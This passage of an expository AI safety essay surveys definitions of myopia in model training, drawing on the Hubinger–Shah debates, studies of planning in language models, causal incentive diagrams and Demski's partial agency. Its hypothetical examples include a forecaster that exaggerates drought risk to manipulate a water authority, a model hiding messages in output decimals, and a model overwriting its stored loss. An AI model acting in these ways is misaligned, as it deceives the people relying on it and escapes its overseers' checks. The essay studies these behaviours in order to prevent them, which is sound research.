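Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the training would converge on the truth even with a per-step myopic adversary. In his example, M and Adv can see a whole row of coin flips, but the human can look at only one coin at a time, and estimates the number of heads as the heads seen so far plus half of the unseen coins. Ideally, M would give the right total immediately and nothing Adv said could change it, but then Adv would get no reward. If Adv instead sometimes revealed a random coin and sometimes stayed silent, M could not know which coins the human would end up seeing, so its predictions would keep changing and Adv would get some reward.

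Hubinger replied that such a strategy is highly non-myopic. Shah disagreed, because once M has adapted to the strategy, Adv expects a positive reward at every step, compared with zero in the ideal case. Hubinger then narrowed his definition. A myopic Adv has to take M as it is and choose the best argument against it, without considering how Adv's own habits have shaped M's training. He compared this to causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what the action causes. He thought ordinary policy-gradient training with γ = 0 was a good start, but that it only removes incentives against this kind of myopia. He called it "pretty unknown" whether his extra checks would ensure it.

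Shah also argued that market making would be weaker than debate. Suppose the task is to add up 1,024 numbers and the human can check only one addition at a time. Two debaters can repeatedly split the list and keep the half they disagree about, which leaves a single number for the human to check after ten rounds. In market making, the human has no reason to trust Adv's total for half the list, so Adv has to go through about a thousand additions. Hubinger answered that Adv could cite M's own predictions for the two halves. Shah accepted this for sums, where each half is a simpler problem, but pointed out that in general the citations could be circular. M's claim that 8 − 5 = 2 could rest on its claim that 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa.

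The stopping rule also affects what M learns to predict. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) describes a version that runs for a fixed number of rounds. If the hydrologist is still changing their mind after the last round, as seems likely for a question about 2060, M learns to predict an unfinished opinion.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested the procedure on existing language models. One copy of a model gave a probability and another copy tried to shift it, until there had been ten judgments or the last three lay within 0.2 of each other. For seven Qwen3 models, the final judgment was more accurate than the first by 6–10% on average, depending on the test. Results for the GPT models ranged from a gain of 2.7% to a loss of 1%. Because the models were only prompted, and not trained on per-step losses, these results are evidence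 that exchanging arguments helps, but not that either model is myopic. Gho and colleagues also describe myopic agents as "blind to past information", which is a limit on memory rather than on how much the agents consider future reward.

A reward for immediate effect can also encourage half-truths. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of an event that a buyer of information considers 10% likely. A persuasive claim raises the estimate to 40%, and further context lowers it to 20%. Suppose the buyer pays for the immediate improvement in their expected logarithmic score. By the paper's formula, a seller who knows both facts earns about 0.31 for the claim alone and 0.04 for the claim with its context, so the seller leaves out the context. Hubinger's scheme should suffer less from this, because M predicts the human's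 final belief. If M expects the context to come out later, the claim alone should move its prediction only to about 20%.

To solve this, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose scoring every contribution at the end, in hindsight, which they present as a generalization of market making. If a second seller supplies the missing context, the claim is then worth about −0.05 and the context 0.09. Each seller is still rewarded for only one contribution, but that reward now depends on what others reveal afterwards. Under Carlsmith's rule, the incentivized episode would therefore last until the end of the procedure, even though nobody adds up rewards across steps. They acknowledge that a seller may still withhold something true if a rival can rebut it cheaply and replying to the rebuttal would cost too much.

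### Three definitions that conflict

Hubinger and Shah had a related argument in 2020 about the word itself. Hubinger had described two imitation-learning methods as myopic because they learn from an expert's demonstrations and not from an expert's ratings. When Shah questioned this, Hubinger conceded that the term was overloaded and listed three conflicting definitions of myopic training:

- training with γ = 0;
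- training with γ = 0 that also rewards causal decision-making in the long run, so that an agent does not, for example, cooperate with its past self in a prisoner's dilemma;
- training in which no human looks at the model's output in order to evaluate it.

Shah replied that the discussion had explicitly adopted the first definition, which the two imitation methods do not meet. He thought the second followed from the first as long as the usual assumptions of reinforcement learning hold, such as clear boundaries between agent and environment and between episodes. Without those assumptions, he was not sure anyone could achieve the second or even define it. Krueger's Q-learning result fits this caveat, because each action changed the next round's rewards and the agent could not observe its previous action.

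The third definition puzzled Shah most. Hubinger's first wording left out the human, and Shah objected that nobody can improve a model without some information about its output. After Hubinger clarified that he meant a human looking at the output, Shah saw no reason why being scored by a person rather than a program would make a model think less myopically. By that standard, he added, most systems trained with deep reinforcement learning would count as myopically trained, including those trained to plan far ahead. He considered the possible defence that a model can manipulate a person but not a program, but doubted that a program could judge manipulative actions without being open to manipulation itself. Hubinger said he agreed with nearly all of this.

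The definitions give different verdicts on a reservoir forecaster that answers a series of questions.

| How the trainers score the series | γ = 0 | γ = 0 and causal | No human looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, γ = 0, old questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning, γ = 0, live questions scored against a market price | Yes | Not reliably | Yes |
| Policy gradient, γ = 0, a hydrologist reads each answer and scores it | Yes | Yes | No |
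| γ = 1 across the series, live questions scored against a market price | No | No | Yes |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the third definition. At γ = 1 the forecaster has a strong incentive to distort today's answer to do better tomorrow, but the training would still count as myopic under that definition because a program does the scoring. The first two definitions are more useful here, and the second is safer because it covers what the training algorithm actually teaches.

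### What counts as a step in a language model?

All of this assumes an agreed definition of a step. For a language model, a step could be a whole forecast or a single token, which is a word fragment. If the step is a token, γ = 0 makes the training nearly useless, because the reasoning before the last token gets no credit. Trainers usually avoid this by applying the reward to every token in the answer. A forecaster that learns to reason this way is not myopic from token to token, since its early tokens get credit for a better answer at the end.

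The first stage of a language model's training looks much more myopic. The model predicts each next token in ordinary text, and each prediction has its own loss, which measures only how well the model predicted that token. But training does not treat the positions in the text separately. Language models are usually transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to pass information from earlier positions to later ones. At each position the model computes a set of numbers, called hidden states, that it can use at later positions. The loss at position 50 therefore depends partly on what the model computed at position 10, and training adjusts that earlier computation as well.

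Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by imagining a separate copy of the model's weights, θᵢ, for each position i. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, the full gradient is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇ℓⱼ with respect to θᵢ.

The terms with j = i improve the present prediction. The terms with j > i change the computation at one position to improve a prediction at a later one. A text of 64 tokens has 2,080 terms, and only 64 of them have j = i.

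A model might then store information for later in two ways. In pre-caching, it computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the current one. In what Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs, the computation that best serves the current token happens to be useful later too. To separate the two, they trained models without the j > i terms. A model trained this way can still read its earlier hidden states, but training doesn't reward it for preparing them for later use. The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest loss such a model can reach and the lowest loss any model of the same design can reach, so a large gap means that pre-caching matters.

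They first built an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position the model receives a random number x. With probability p, it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it has to repeat the current number. For a small model, computing ten sines at once is much harder than computing each sine as its number arrives and adding them up when necessary.

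| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Loss after myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic models learned very little of the sum. Wu and colleagues found that the ordinary models' hidden states contained the sine of each number as soon as the number arrived. They found this even at p = 0.01, where there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need the sine.

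The gap was much smaller on ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million short passages. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a gap of 0.12. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, even though its training gave it no incentive to prepare for later positions. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text and then fell behind, as one would expect if it used none of its computation to help later predictions.

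They also measured how much worse the ordinary model predicts the next token because it prepares for later ones. They trained another model that read the ordinary model's finished hidden states and could use all its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Both results suggest that a small language model relies mostly on breadcrumbs.

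In a second set of experiments, on Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size, and pre-caching became noticeable in the largest models. This evidence is less clean, because Wu and colleagues started with models that had already been trained the ordinary way, then trained them further by each method. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, much shorter than the reasoning behind a typical forecast. Turtel and colleagues' forecaster has more than ten times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model tested, so it would do considerably more pre-caching if the trend continued.

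Pre-caching is a weak form of non-myopia. The model prepares hidden computation for the next few words of a text, and the next word may depend on what comes after it anyway. A model that does this would not necessarily give a false forecast today to get an easier question tomorrow. But the same route through attention can connect forecasts that trainers mean to keep separate. If the forecaster's answers for Monday and Tuesday are part of one continuous text, and its trainers use a policy-gradient method with γ = 0, Tuesday's reward doesn't make Monday's answer more or less likely, so the model gets no credit for shading that answer. However, Tuesday's answer depends on hidden states from Monday's part of the text, and the update for Tuesday also changes how the model computes them. The forecaster can therefore learn to prepare for Tuesday's question during Monday's part of the text, which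 may slightly reduce Monday's accuracy.

Trainers can prevent this by blocking the gradient between the two forecasts, as Wu and colleagues did between tokens, or by starting a new text for each forecast. Blocking the gradient still lets the forecaster read Monday's notes on Tuesday. Starting a new text also removes those notes, unless the trainers copy them across.

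## Is it myopic if the limit is on what it thinks about?

Researchers use "cognitive myopia" and "myopic cognition" for very different limits on a system's thinking. A system has cognitive myopia if it does not think about the future at all. It has myopic cognition, in Hubinger's sense, if its goal concerns only its own answer, however much it thinks about the future. A reservoir forecaster lacks cognitive myopia almost by definition, but it can have myopic cognition even if it models 2060 in detail.

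### A ban on thinking about the future

The 2023 essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, which defines cognitive myopia, argues that a system with this limit would probably be much less capable, because many tasks require some anticipation. For example, a language model predicting the next move in a recorded chess game does better if it works out the opponent's replies several moves ahead, even though it is scored only on the next move.

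Training on an immediate score likewise favours a forecaster that considers the distant future. Suppose that 20% of the reservoirs in its old questions ran dry, and that projections of rainfall and demand divide the reservoirs into two equal groups, with 5% and 35% chances of running dry. A forecaster that ignores the projections and always answers 0.20 has an expected Brier score of 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, where lower is better. One that uses the projections to answer 0.05 or 0.35 has an expected score of (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 2, or about 0.138.

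A cognitively myopic forecaster is still conceivable. It could turn today's water level into a probability using a formula fitted to old cases, without ever representing a dry summer in the 2050s. But the result would still be a claim about 2060, and the definition doesn't specify how much a system must represent before it counts as thinking about the future. The ban is also broader than its purpose, which is to stop a system from choosing its answer because of the effects the answer would have. Calculating rainfall in 2060 is harmless in itself, but the ban rules it out too.

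### Goals over outputs

Hubinger proposed a narrower limit in a reply to one of Demski's 2019 essays. He distinguished goals about the state of the world, goals about the system's own experience, and goals about its output. A forecaster with a goal about the world might aim to keep the reservoir full, so it would favour whichever answer makes the authority save water. A forecaster with a goal about its own experience might aim to receive good scores. Hubinger thought such a system could gather resources to run simulations of itself having the experiences it aims for.

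A forecaster with a goal over outputs has a goal only about its answer, such as giving the best estimate its evidence supports. It may simulate thirty-four years of weather to find that estimate, but its goal does not cover what happens after it answers. Hubinger thought a system might be safe if it did not consider how its output would affect the world.

In 2020 he made this his working definition. An agent thinks myopically if its goal is a function of its output across a Cartesian boundary, an idealized line between an agent and its environment. In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, actions cross this line from the agent to the environment and observations cross it the other way, while the agent's internal states stay inside and the environment's states stay outside. The essay classifies question-answering agents as having goals over both actions and internal states, because the answer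 they value depends on the question. The forecaster fits this description, since whether 0.30 is a good answer depends on the question and the evidence the forecaster has.

Another participant in the 2019 discussion added that "output" must mean the answer as the program formally defines it, not the memory cells that store it. If the system's goal were about the cells, it would be a goal about the world, and the system would have a reason to protect the computer after answering.

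### Can any goal become a goal over outputs?

Demski objected that anyone can convert a goal over the world into an equivalent goal over outputs, by giving each answer the expected value of its results. If V(s) is the value of a state of the world s, the value of an answer a is

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) V(s).

Suppose the forecaster wants the reservoir to survive until 2060. It expects that an answer of 0.30 would leave a 70% chance of survival, while an answer of 0.60 would alarm the authority into building a pipeline and raise the chance to 90%. Then U(0.30) = 0.70 and U(0.60) = 0.90. U assigns values only to answers, but a system that maximizes U will exaggerate the risk exactly as a system that cares about 2060 would.

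Demski assumed that Hubinger meant to allow only sufficiently simple goals over outputs. Hubinger replied that he had almost written "simple", but simplicity was the wrong measure. He wanted a function of the output that does not pass through the output's consequences.

This answer rules out U if the forecaster calculates it by predicting the pipeline. But behaviour alone can't show whether a forecaster is myopic in this sense, because two systems that assign the same values will give the same answers however they calculated them. Someone has to look inside the system, and even that may not be enough to tell. Training could leave a forecaster with a fixed habit of exaggerating droughts. It would then answer 0.60 without considering any consequences, and would still count as myopic. An honest forecaster may also have to predict how the authority will react, because the reaction affects whether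 the reservoir runs dry. An inspector would find the pipeline in its calculations and would have to work out whether it was part of the estimate or part of the goal.

A later exchange suggests a partial test of behaviour. Demski saw no significant difference between training a system by Q-learning and training it to imitate a Q-learner. Hubinger agreed the training could be the same but thought the resulting systems could differ inside. An imitator copies the original's odd habits, while a system that pursues the reward directly drops them. Suppose the trainers score the reservoir forecaster against a hydrologist who always rounds to the nearest 0.10. A forecaster that aims to match the hydrologist will also round, unlike one that aims to report the true chance. However, a forecaster with a goal for 2060 would round too if it aimed to keep its good record. The test can therefore rule out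 the intended goal over outputs but can't confirm it.

Shah reported that he, Demski and Ngo all saw benefits in myopic cognition but doubted that myopic training would produce it. Another question in the same discussion was why training a model to imitate a person who pursues some goal would favour a model that asks how the person would pursue the goal over one that simply pursues it. Hubinger's definition describes a property that would be useful, but it doesn't give trainers a way to produce it.

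### An experiment on steering

A similar disagreement arose over a late 2022 experiment in which Murphy and Megan prompted OpenAI's language models to choose at random between two answers, labelled A and B. One answer was abusive or false and the other was a polite offer of help. They compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. The letters themselves are harmless, so they reasoned that a model which avoided the abusive answer's letter must be anticipating the text that would follow it.

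They used 1,088 of these prompts and 1,122 control prompts, in which both options were abusive or both were helpful. The base GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, clearly favoured the helpful option. Murphy and Megan advise readers to widen the error bars, because the prompts combined only about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates.

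They had expected this result from models that received feedback on whole completions, but OpenAI had trained most of these models to imitate human demonstrations and highly rated samples. They also realized that a myopic model could behave the same way. It might treat the letter A as bad just because abusive text appears next to it in the prompt, without anticipating anything.

They therefore designed a follow-up that compares prompts where the letter alone is a full answer with prompts that imply the model should repeat the whole option. If a model avoids the abusive option more strongly when it would have to repeat the abuse, that would suggest it anticipates the repetition. The follow-up was still under way when they published.

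In the comments on *Steering Behaviour*, the post that describes the experiment, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that ordinary grammar already proves the point, because a model cannot choose well between "a" and "an" without some idea of the next word. When gwern's prompt described an orange predator from India in a zoo cage, GPT-3 preferred "a", which fits "tiger". When the prompt described a clever orange ape from Indonesia, GPT-3 split 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", and wrote "orangutan" after either one. gwern attributed the split to the many people who write "a orangutan", but conceded that the different wording of the two prompts might have influenced the choice of article.

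Murphy and Megan accepted that GPT-3 was probably inferring later words, but denied that this made it non-myopic. They defined a model as myopic if all its processing serves to reduce its loss on the next token. Inferring "orangutan" reduces that loss by helping the model predict "an". A non-myopic model would do worse on "an" in order to do better on "orangutan".

The reservoir forecaster's reasoning about 2060 is like the inferred "orangutan", because it uses something later to get the present answer right. This makes the forecaster non-myopic by gwern's definition, which is close to cognitive myopia. By Murphy and Megan's definition, it is myopic unless it gives a worse answer today to improve a later score. Their definition resembles Hubinger's because both depend on what the thinking is for, but they define that purpose by the training loss, while he defines it by the system's goal.

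Another commenter doubted that a model's behaviour could show its purpose at all. A model might avoid offensive text because its prompt describes an inoffensive assistant, because it learned to imitate a model with that prompt, or because training penalized it at the end of any offensive conversation. It would avoid the same tokens in every case, so the commenter thought it should count as myopic in all of them or none. Murphy and Megan thought avoidance was consistent with myopia if the prompt explained it, but was a likely sign of non-myopia if the model had been trained on whole completions without such a prompt. Their label therefore depends on the model's history. That is reasonable if they treat the history as evidence about the model's internal workings, but the history can't replace examining those workings.

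### Evidence that language models plan ahead

Researchers have since looked for planning inside models. The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a future word from a model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. For them, a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to produce that word (forward planning) and shapes the words that lead up to it (backward planning). *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also requires an effect on the words in between.

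Anthropic researchers reported the best-known case in 2025. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit", so the planned word had also affected the words leading up to it. They also inserted unrelated planned words into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

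Claude is a closed model, so outsiders could not repeat the work. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, devised simpler tests and ran them on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in hidden states between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added that difference to the hidden states at the end of a new first line. Most models switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. To check the words leading up to the rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. Every model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line had prepared for it. Altering hidden states in the same way for questions changed the choice between "a" and "an" before the answer in all 23 models.

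Hanna and Ameisen tested gwern's example more carefully. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant". The model with 14 billion parameters predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always predicted "a". Features for the planned noun were active before the model produced the article. Switching them off made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them where a model had failed made it more likely. The prompt stayed the same, so differences in wording could not explain the change.

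The two studies disagree about planning in poetry. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger Qwen-3 models often switched to the new rhyme, but the rest of the second line fitted that rhyme no better than the original line had. They concluded that these models rarely plan a whole line around its ending. Maar and colleagues found at least some preparation in every model, including Qwen-3. The difference may come from the methods, since Maar and colleagues shifted the whole hidden state, while Hanna and Ameisen changed individual sound features that their search only partly captured.

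A probe can mislead by finding information at a position where it has almost no effect on the model's output, as Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?*. Their probes found the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the hidden state at that point with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions used the new rhyme, although this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, and those models still relied on the last word of the first line.

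How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on text from artificial grammars prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held more information about later steps.

### What the planning is for

Murphy and Megan asked whether a model looks ahead to improve its next prediction or a later one. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that training rewards both. Wu and colleagues found little deliberate preparation for later tokens in small models and more in larger ones.

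Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, examined individual features of the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They removed one feature at a time and divided the resulting change in later predictions by the change in the next prediction. A high ratio means that the feature mainly affects later predictions. They then measured how much each feature helped to predict tokens up to five positions ahead. The most helpful features tended to have low ratios, so in this model, information about later words seems to come mostly from features that also help with the next word. This supports Murphy and Megan's reading, though it is a correlation in one fairly small model.

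Training a model on its own output may change this. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining creates little pressure to plan, because the training text supplies the right word even after a bad prediction. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, so a forecaster trained that way would face more pressure to plan its reasoning. Maar and colleagues also found stronger planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions.

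The larger models in these studies, at least, represent words they have not yet written and use them to choose the current one, so they are not cognitively myopic if the definition forbids all thought about the future. This adds little to the verdict on the reservoir forecaster, which already discusses 2060 openly in its reasoning. The experiments also concern a model's own upcoming words rather than events in 2060. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break.

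Planned rhymes provide almost no evidence about Hubinger's myopic cognition, because a model could plan them with either a myopic or a non-myopic goal. Poets choose their words with the rhyme in mind, so a model that aims only to predict the next word of a poem has to consider the rhyme too. Evidence against myopic cognition would have to show that the model chooses its output for the effects that output will have.

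Researchers could use the same tools to look for the forecaster's representation of how the authority will react to its answer, suppress it, and ask an old question whose outcome the reaction cannot affect. If the answer changed, the forecaster was probably taking consequences into account. If it didn't, the researchers might have missed the relevant representation. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) warns against treating a failed search as proof of absence. Sion used a probe to look in a language model's hidden states for the paths it had not chosen in a symbolic task. In the best-controlled version, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Sion draws no conclusion from this about whether the model had considered those paths.

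## Is it myopic if the limit is on which consequences its choices respond to?

A reservoir forecaster may know that a high estimate would frighten the water authority into building a pipeline, yet give the pipeline no weight when it chooses its answer. The fourth family of definitions distinguishes between knowing about a consequence and taking it into account when choosing. We can test for this by cutting one causal path from the forecaster's answer to the world, holding its beliefs about everything else fixed, and checking whether its answer changes.

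A forecaster that aims to keep the reservoir from running dry reports a 0.60 chance that it will, instead of 0.30, to get the pipeline built. If it becomes convinced that the authority will never see the answer, it no longer has a reason to exaggerate. A forecaster that only reports what its evidence supports gives 0.30 in both cases. The comparison is cleanest if the forecaster is asked for the chance that the reservoir runs dry supposing nobody acts on the forecast. Otherwise an honest forecaster might also change its answer, because whether the authority sees the forecast can affect whether the reservoir runs dry.

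In a diagram where each arrow stands for a direct causal influence, an arrow leads from the evidence to the answer. The answer has one arrow to the score and another to the authority's decision about the pipeline. That decision, rainfall and demand each have an arrow to the reservoir in 2060. The score also has an arrow from whatever the trainers compare the answer with. If they compare it with the known outcome of an old question, no arrow leads from the reservoir in 2060 to the score.

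### Reading incentives from a causal diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, worked out what such diagrams reveal about an agent that makes a single decision to maximize some utility. They say that the agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if influencing X is a means of getting utility. Formally, every optimal policy must satisfy

E[U(X_d) | evidence] ≠ E[U | evidence].

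U is the utility the agent gets from its actual decision. U(X_d) is the utility it would get if that decision stood but X behaved as though the agent had decided d instead.

Suppose the trainers score the reservoir forecaster against its own spring forecast, and the authority restricts water use over the winter if the first answer is 0.30 or more. The spring forecast will be 0.35 with restrictions and 0.40 without them. The best first answer is then 0.35, with a squared error of 0. If the forecaster gave that same answer but the authority acted as though it were 0.10, there would be no restrictions, the spring forecast would be 0.40, and the squared error would rise to 0.0025. The forecaster therefore has a control incentive on the restrictions.

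Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to the utility. With old questions, arrows lead from the answer to the pipeline and the reservoir in 2060, but none continue to the score. A forecaster that cares only about its score therefore has no control incentive on either. It would benefit from controlling the old outcome, since it could then make its answer correct, but no path leads from the answer to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that the same graphical criterion applies to intention, so this forecaster could not intend the pipeline even if it foresaw it.

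The answer may still cause the pipeline to be built as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change something is different from having an incentive to preserve it. The forecaster has no reason to fill or drain the reservoir, and no reason to avoid doing either by accident.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the recommender has an incentive to influence opinions. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user. Changing the user's real opinions then no longer affects the reward, but this only helps if the model predicts what the user would click if earlier posts had not changed their opinions.

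That condition fails if a hydrologist reads the forecast, expects it to prompt a pipeline and lowers the comparison estimate. The forecast then affects the score through the hydrologist's estimate, not through the real reservoir. By the graphical criterion, the forecaster has an incentive to influence the hydrologist but none to influence the reservoir, even though its score depends on the expected effect on the reservoir. Carlsmith's causal rule for episodes has the same gap.

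The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it can give the wrong answer if the diagram leaves out a path. In the comments on *Partial Agency*, a 2019 essay by Abram Demski, Wei Dai described a path that people tend to omit. The computer stores the loss in memory, so a model whose goal was a low number in that location could output text that exploited a flaw in the scoring program and overwrote the number. Another commenter said they would be very surprised to see this, because such a goal requires a complicated model of the computer and training tends to produce simpler goals. Wei Dai asked whether enough further training on varied data would favour that goal anyway, since the simpler goals would score slightly worse.

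### Why training ignores some of the paths

A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is present, but a learner may never act on it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to pursue it even with unlimited capacity and experience. In their prisoner's dilemma, the incentive to cooperate with one's future self was always present, but ordinary policy-gradient training hid it.

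Demski's *Partial Agency* offers an explanation based on two channels through which a predictor's adjustable numbers, w, affect its total loss. The legitimate channel is the quality of each prediction, and the illegitimate one is the effect of earlier answers on later questions. If the loss is L(w, w), with one argument for each channel, its full gradient is ∂₁L + ∂₂L, but ordinary training follows only ∂₁L. It treats the second argument as a constant, which machine learning researchers call a stop-gradient. Demski calls an agent partial if it optimizes through some channels and ignores others. People want this in a predictor, because its beliefs should change to fit the reservoir and never the other way round.

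A system could still come to use the illegitimate channel by chance. Suppose one part of the forecaster's network distorts Monday's answer, which makes Tuesday's question easy. Monday's update weakens that part because the distortion made the answer less accurate. Tuesday's update strengthens whatever produced the easy answer, which may be other parts of the network that had nothing to do with the distortion. Demski compares these parts to parasites because they benefit from the distortion without being weakened for it. The distortion can survive if the same part both distorts Monday's answer and produces Tuesday's, but he considers this fragile.

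He tentatively concludes that learning produces partial agents by default, because a learner needs to face similar situations repeatedly and get feedback on each. Krueger's experiments suggest a limit to this, since population-based training taught agents to sacrifice present reward. This method copies whole networks, so it preserves the distorting part together with the parts that benefit.

Demski tried to make the idea precise a few weeks later in "Defining Myopia". He uses weights to represent how much each reward counts in each decision. Absolute myopia, his term for per-step myopia, puts all the weight on the decision's own reward, while episodic myopia spreads it equally over the episode. He calls a set of weights myopic if it is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that decisions at different times give the same rewards different relative weights.

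An absolutely myopic forecaster gives its honest answer on Monday. On Tuesday, when only Tuesday's score counts, it would prefer to have distorted Monday's answer. With a discount factor of 0.5, this conflict does not arise, because Tuesday's reward counts twice as much as Wednesday's whether the forecaster is deciding on Monday or Tuesday. By this definition, a forecaster with a discount factor of 0.05 is not myopic, even though it may never find a distortion worth making. The definition therefore depends on the structure of a forecaster's preferences and can classify two forecasters differently even when they give identical answers.

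Demski saw that absolute myopia is also too weak for his purpose. It stops a forecaster from sacrificing one score to improve another, but it still lets the forecaster influence the world to improve its present score, for instance by choosing whichever of several self-fulfilling forecasts scores best. He considered a broader definition of myopia, as refusing certain changes that would improve some rewards without reducing others. That definition covers this kind of influence, but he found it unsatisfying because it describes only what an agent fails to do.

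### Training that is blind to consequences

Consequence-blindness closes this gap by excluding every effect of the output. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that training a language model on human text is consequence-blind because the model's predictions can't change text that already exists. Training on old forecasting questions is also consequence-blind, but training on live questions scored against the forecaster's own later answers is not.

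The essay also claims that the same training makes a model sacrifice accuracy on one word for accuracy on later ones. This may seem to contradict consequence-blindness, and a commenter built a small model to show that it doesn't. Each training example is a triplet (x, z₁, z₂). The model has to predict z₁ from x, and then z₂ from x and z₁. For a forecaster, x might be a 1990 report on a reservoir, z₁ whether the water fell below half by 2005, and z₂ whether the reservoir ran dry by 2024. The model has three parts:

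- y = f(x), an internal summary of the report;
- ẑ₁ = g₁(y), the first prediction;
- ẑ₂ = g₂(y, z₁), the second prediction.

The error on z₁ adjusts f and g₁, and the error on z₂ adjusts f and g₂. When g₂ predicts z₂, it receives the true z₁ from the record instead of the model's own guess.

Both predictions rely on f, so there is a trade-off between them if the summary is too small to hold everything. Suppose it has room for only one fact. Keeping the rainfall trend gives errors of 0.10 on z₁ and 0.20 on z₂, while keeping the demand trend gives 0.12 and 0.15. Training favours the demand trend because its total error is lower (0.27 instead of 0.30), even though the first prediction is worse. The model as a whole therefore lacks per-step myopia. The conflict would disappear if the summary had room for both facts, and others in the discussion agreed that the effect depends on limited capacity.

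Steering would be a different kind of sacrifice, in which the model makes a worse first prediction to get an easier second question. Suppose reservoirs that stayed above half in 2005 never ran dry by 2024, while the others are hard to predict. A forecaster that sought easy questions would predict "stayed above half" too often. But g₂ receives the recorded level whatever g₁ predicted. If the true chance of falling below half is 0.50, lowering the prediction to 0.10 raises the expected squared error on z₁ by 0.16 and leaves the error on z₂ unchanged. Training therefore does not reward the model for trying to make the future easier to predict.

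It also doesn't reward g₁ for passing on hidden messages. In the commenter's example, z₁ is the x-th Fibonacci number, z₂ is the next one, and only g₁ is powerful enough to calculate them from scratch. For x = 10, g₁ could output 55.0000000000034, which hides the previous number, 34, in the decimals. Then g₂ would only need to add 34 and 55. But training doesn't use the error on z₂ to adjust g₁, and the extra digits slightly increase the error on z₁, so training removes them.

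This protection weakens if g₂ receives the model's own guess, ẑ₁, during training. The error on z₂ can then flow back through ẑ₁ to f, and training pushes f to make g₁ produce guesses that help g₂. A stop-gradient on ẑ₁ prevents this. The same applies to a forecaster that reads its own earlier answers during training.

The trade-off inside f exists in real language models, though Wu and colleagues found that it was small in small models. The essay reports similar informal experiments at the AI company Conjecture, with four ordinary transformers and four whose training could not reward preparation for later words. The models ranged from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The restriction barely reduced performance at the smallest size and reduced it more at larger sizes, but the essay gives no figures.

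A consequence-blind forecaster ignores the effect of its answer, so it will be wrong whenever that effect is large. The property limits a model's reasons for an output more than the output's content. If someone asks a consequence-blind model to write as an ambitious water company's director would, the text may well contain plans to gain power, because such a person would write them. The argument also depends on training data that the model did not influence. As more of the news describes events that earlier forecasters influenced, past outcomes will partly reflect how systems like the new one behave, and the essay leaves open what training then teaches.

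### Ignoring only the effects on other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a post from August 2021, proposes a narrower limit. LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory". Before choosing, an LCDT agent takes its causal model of the world and removes the last link in every path from its decision to any other decision, including its own future ones. It replaces each removed influence with a fixed guess about what the other agent will do.

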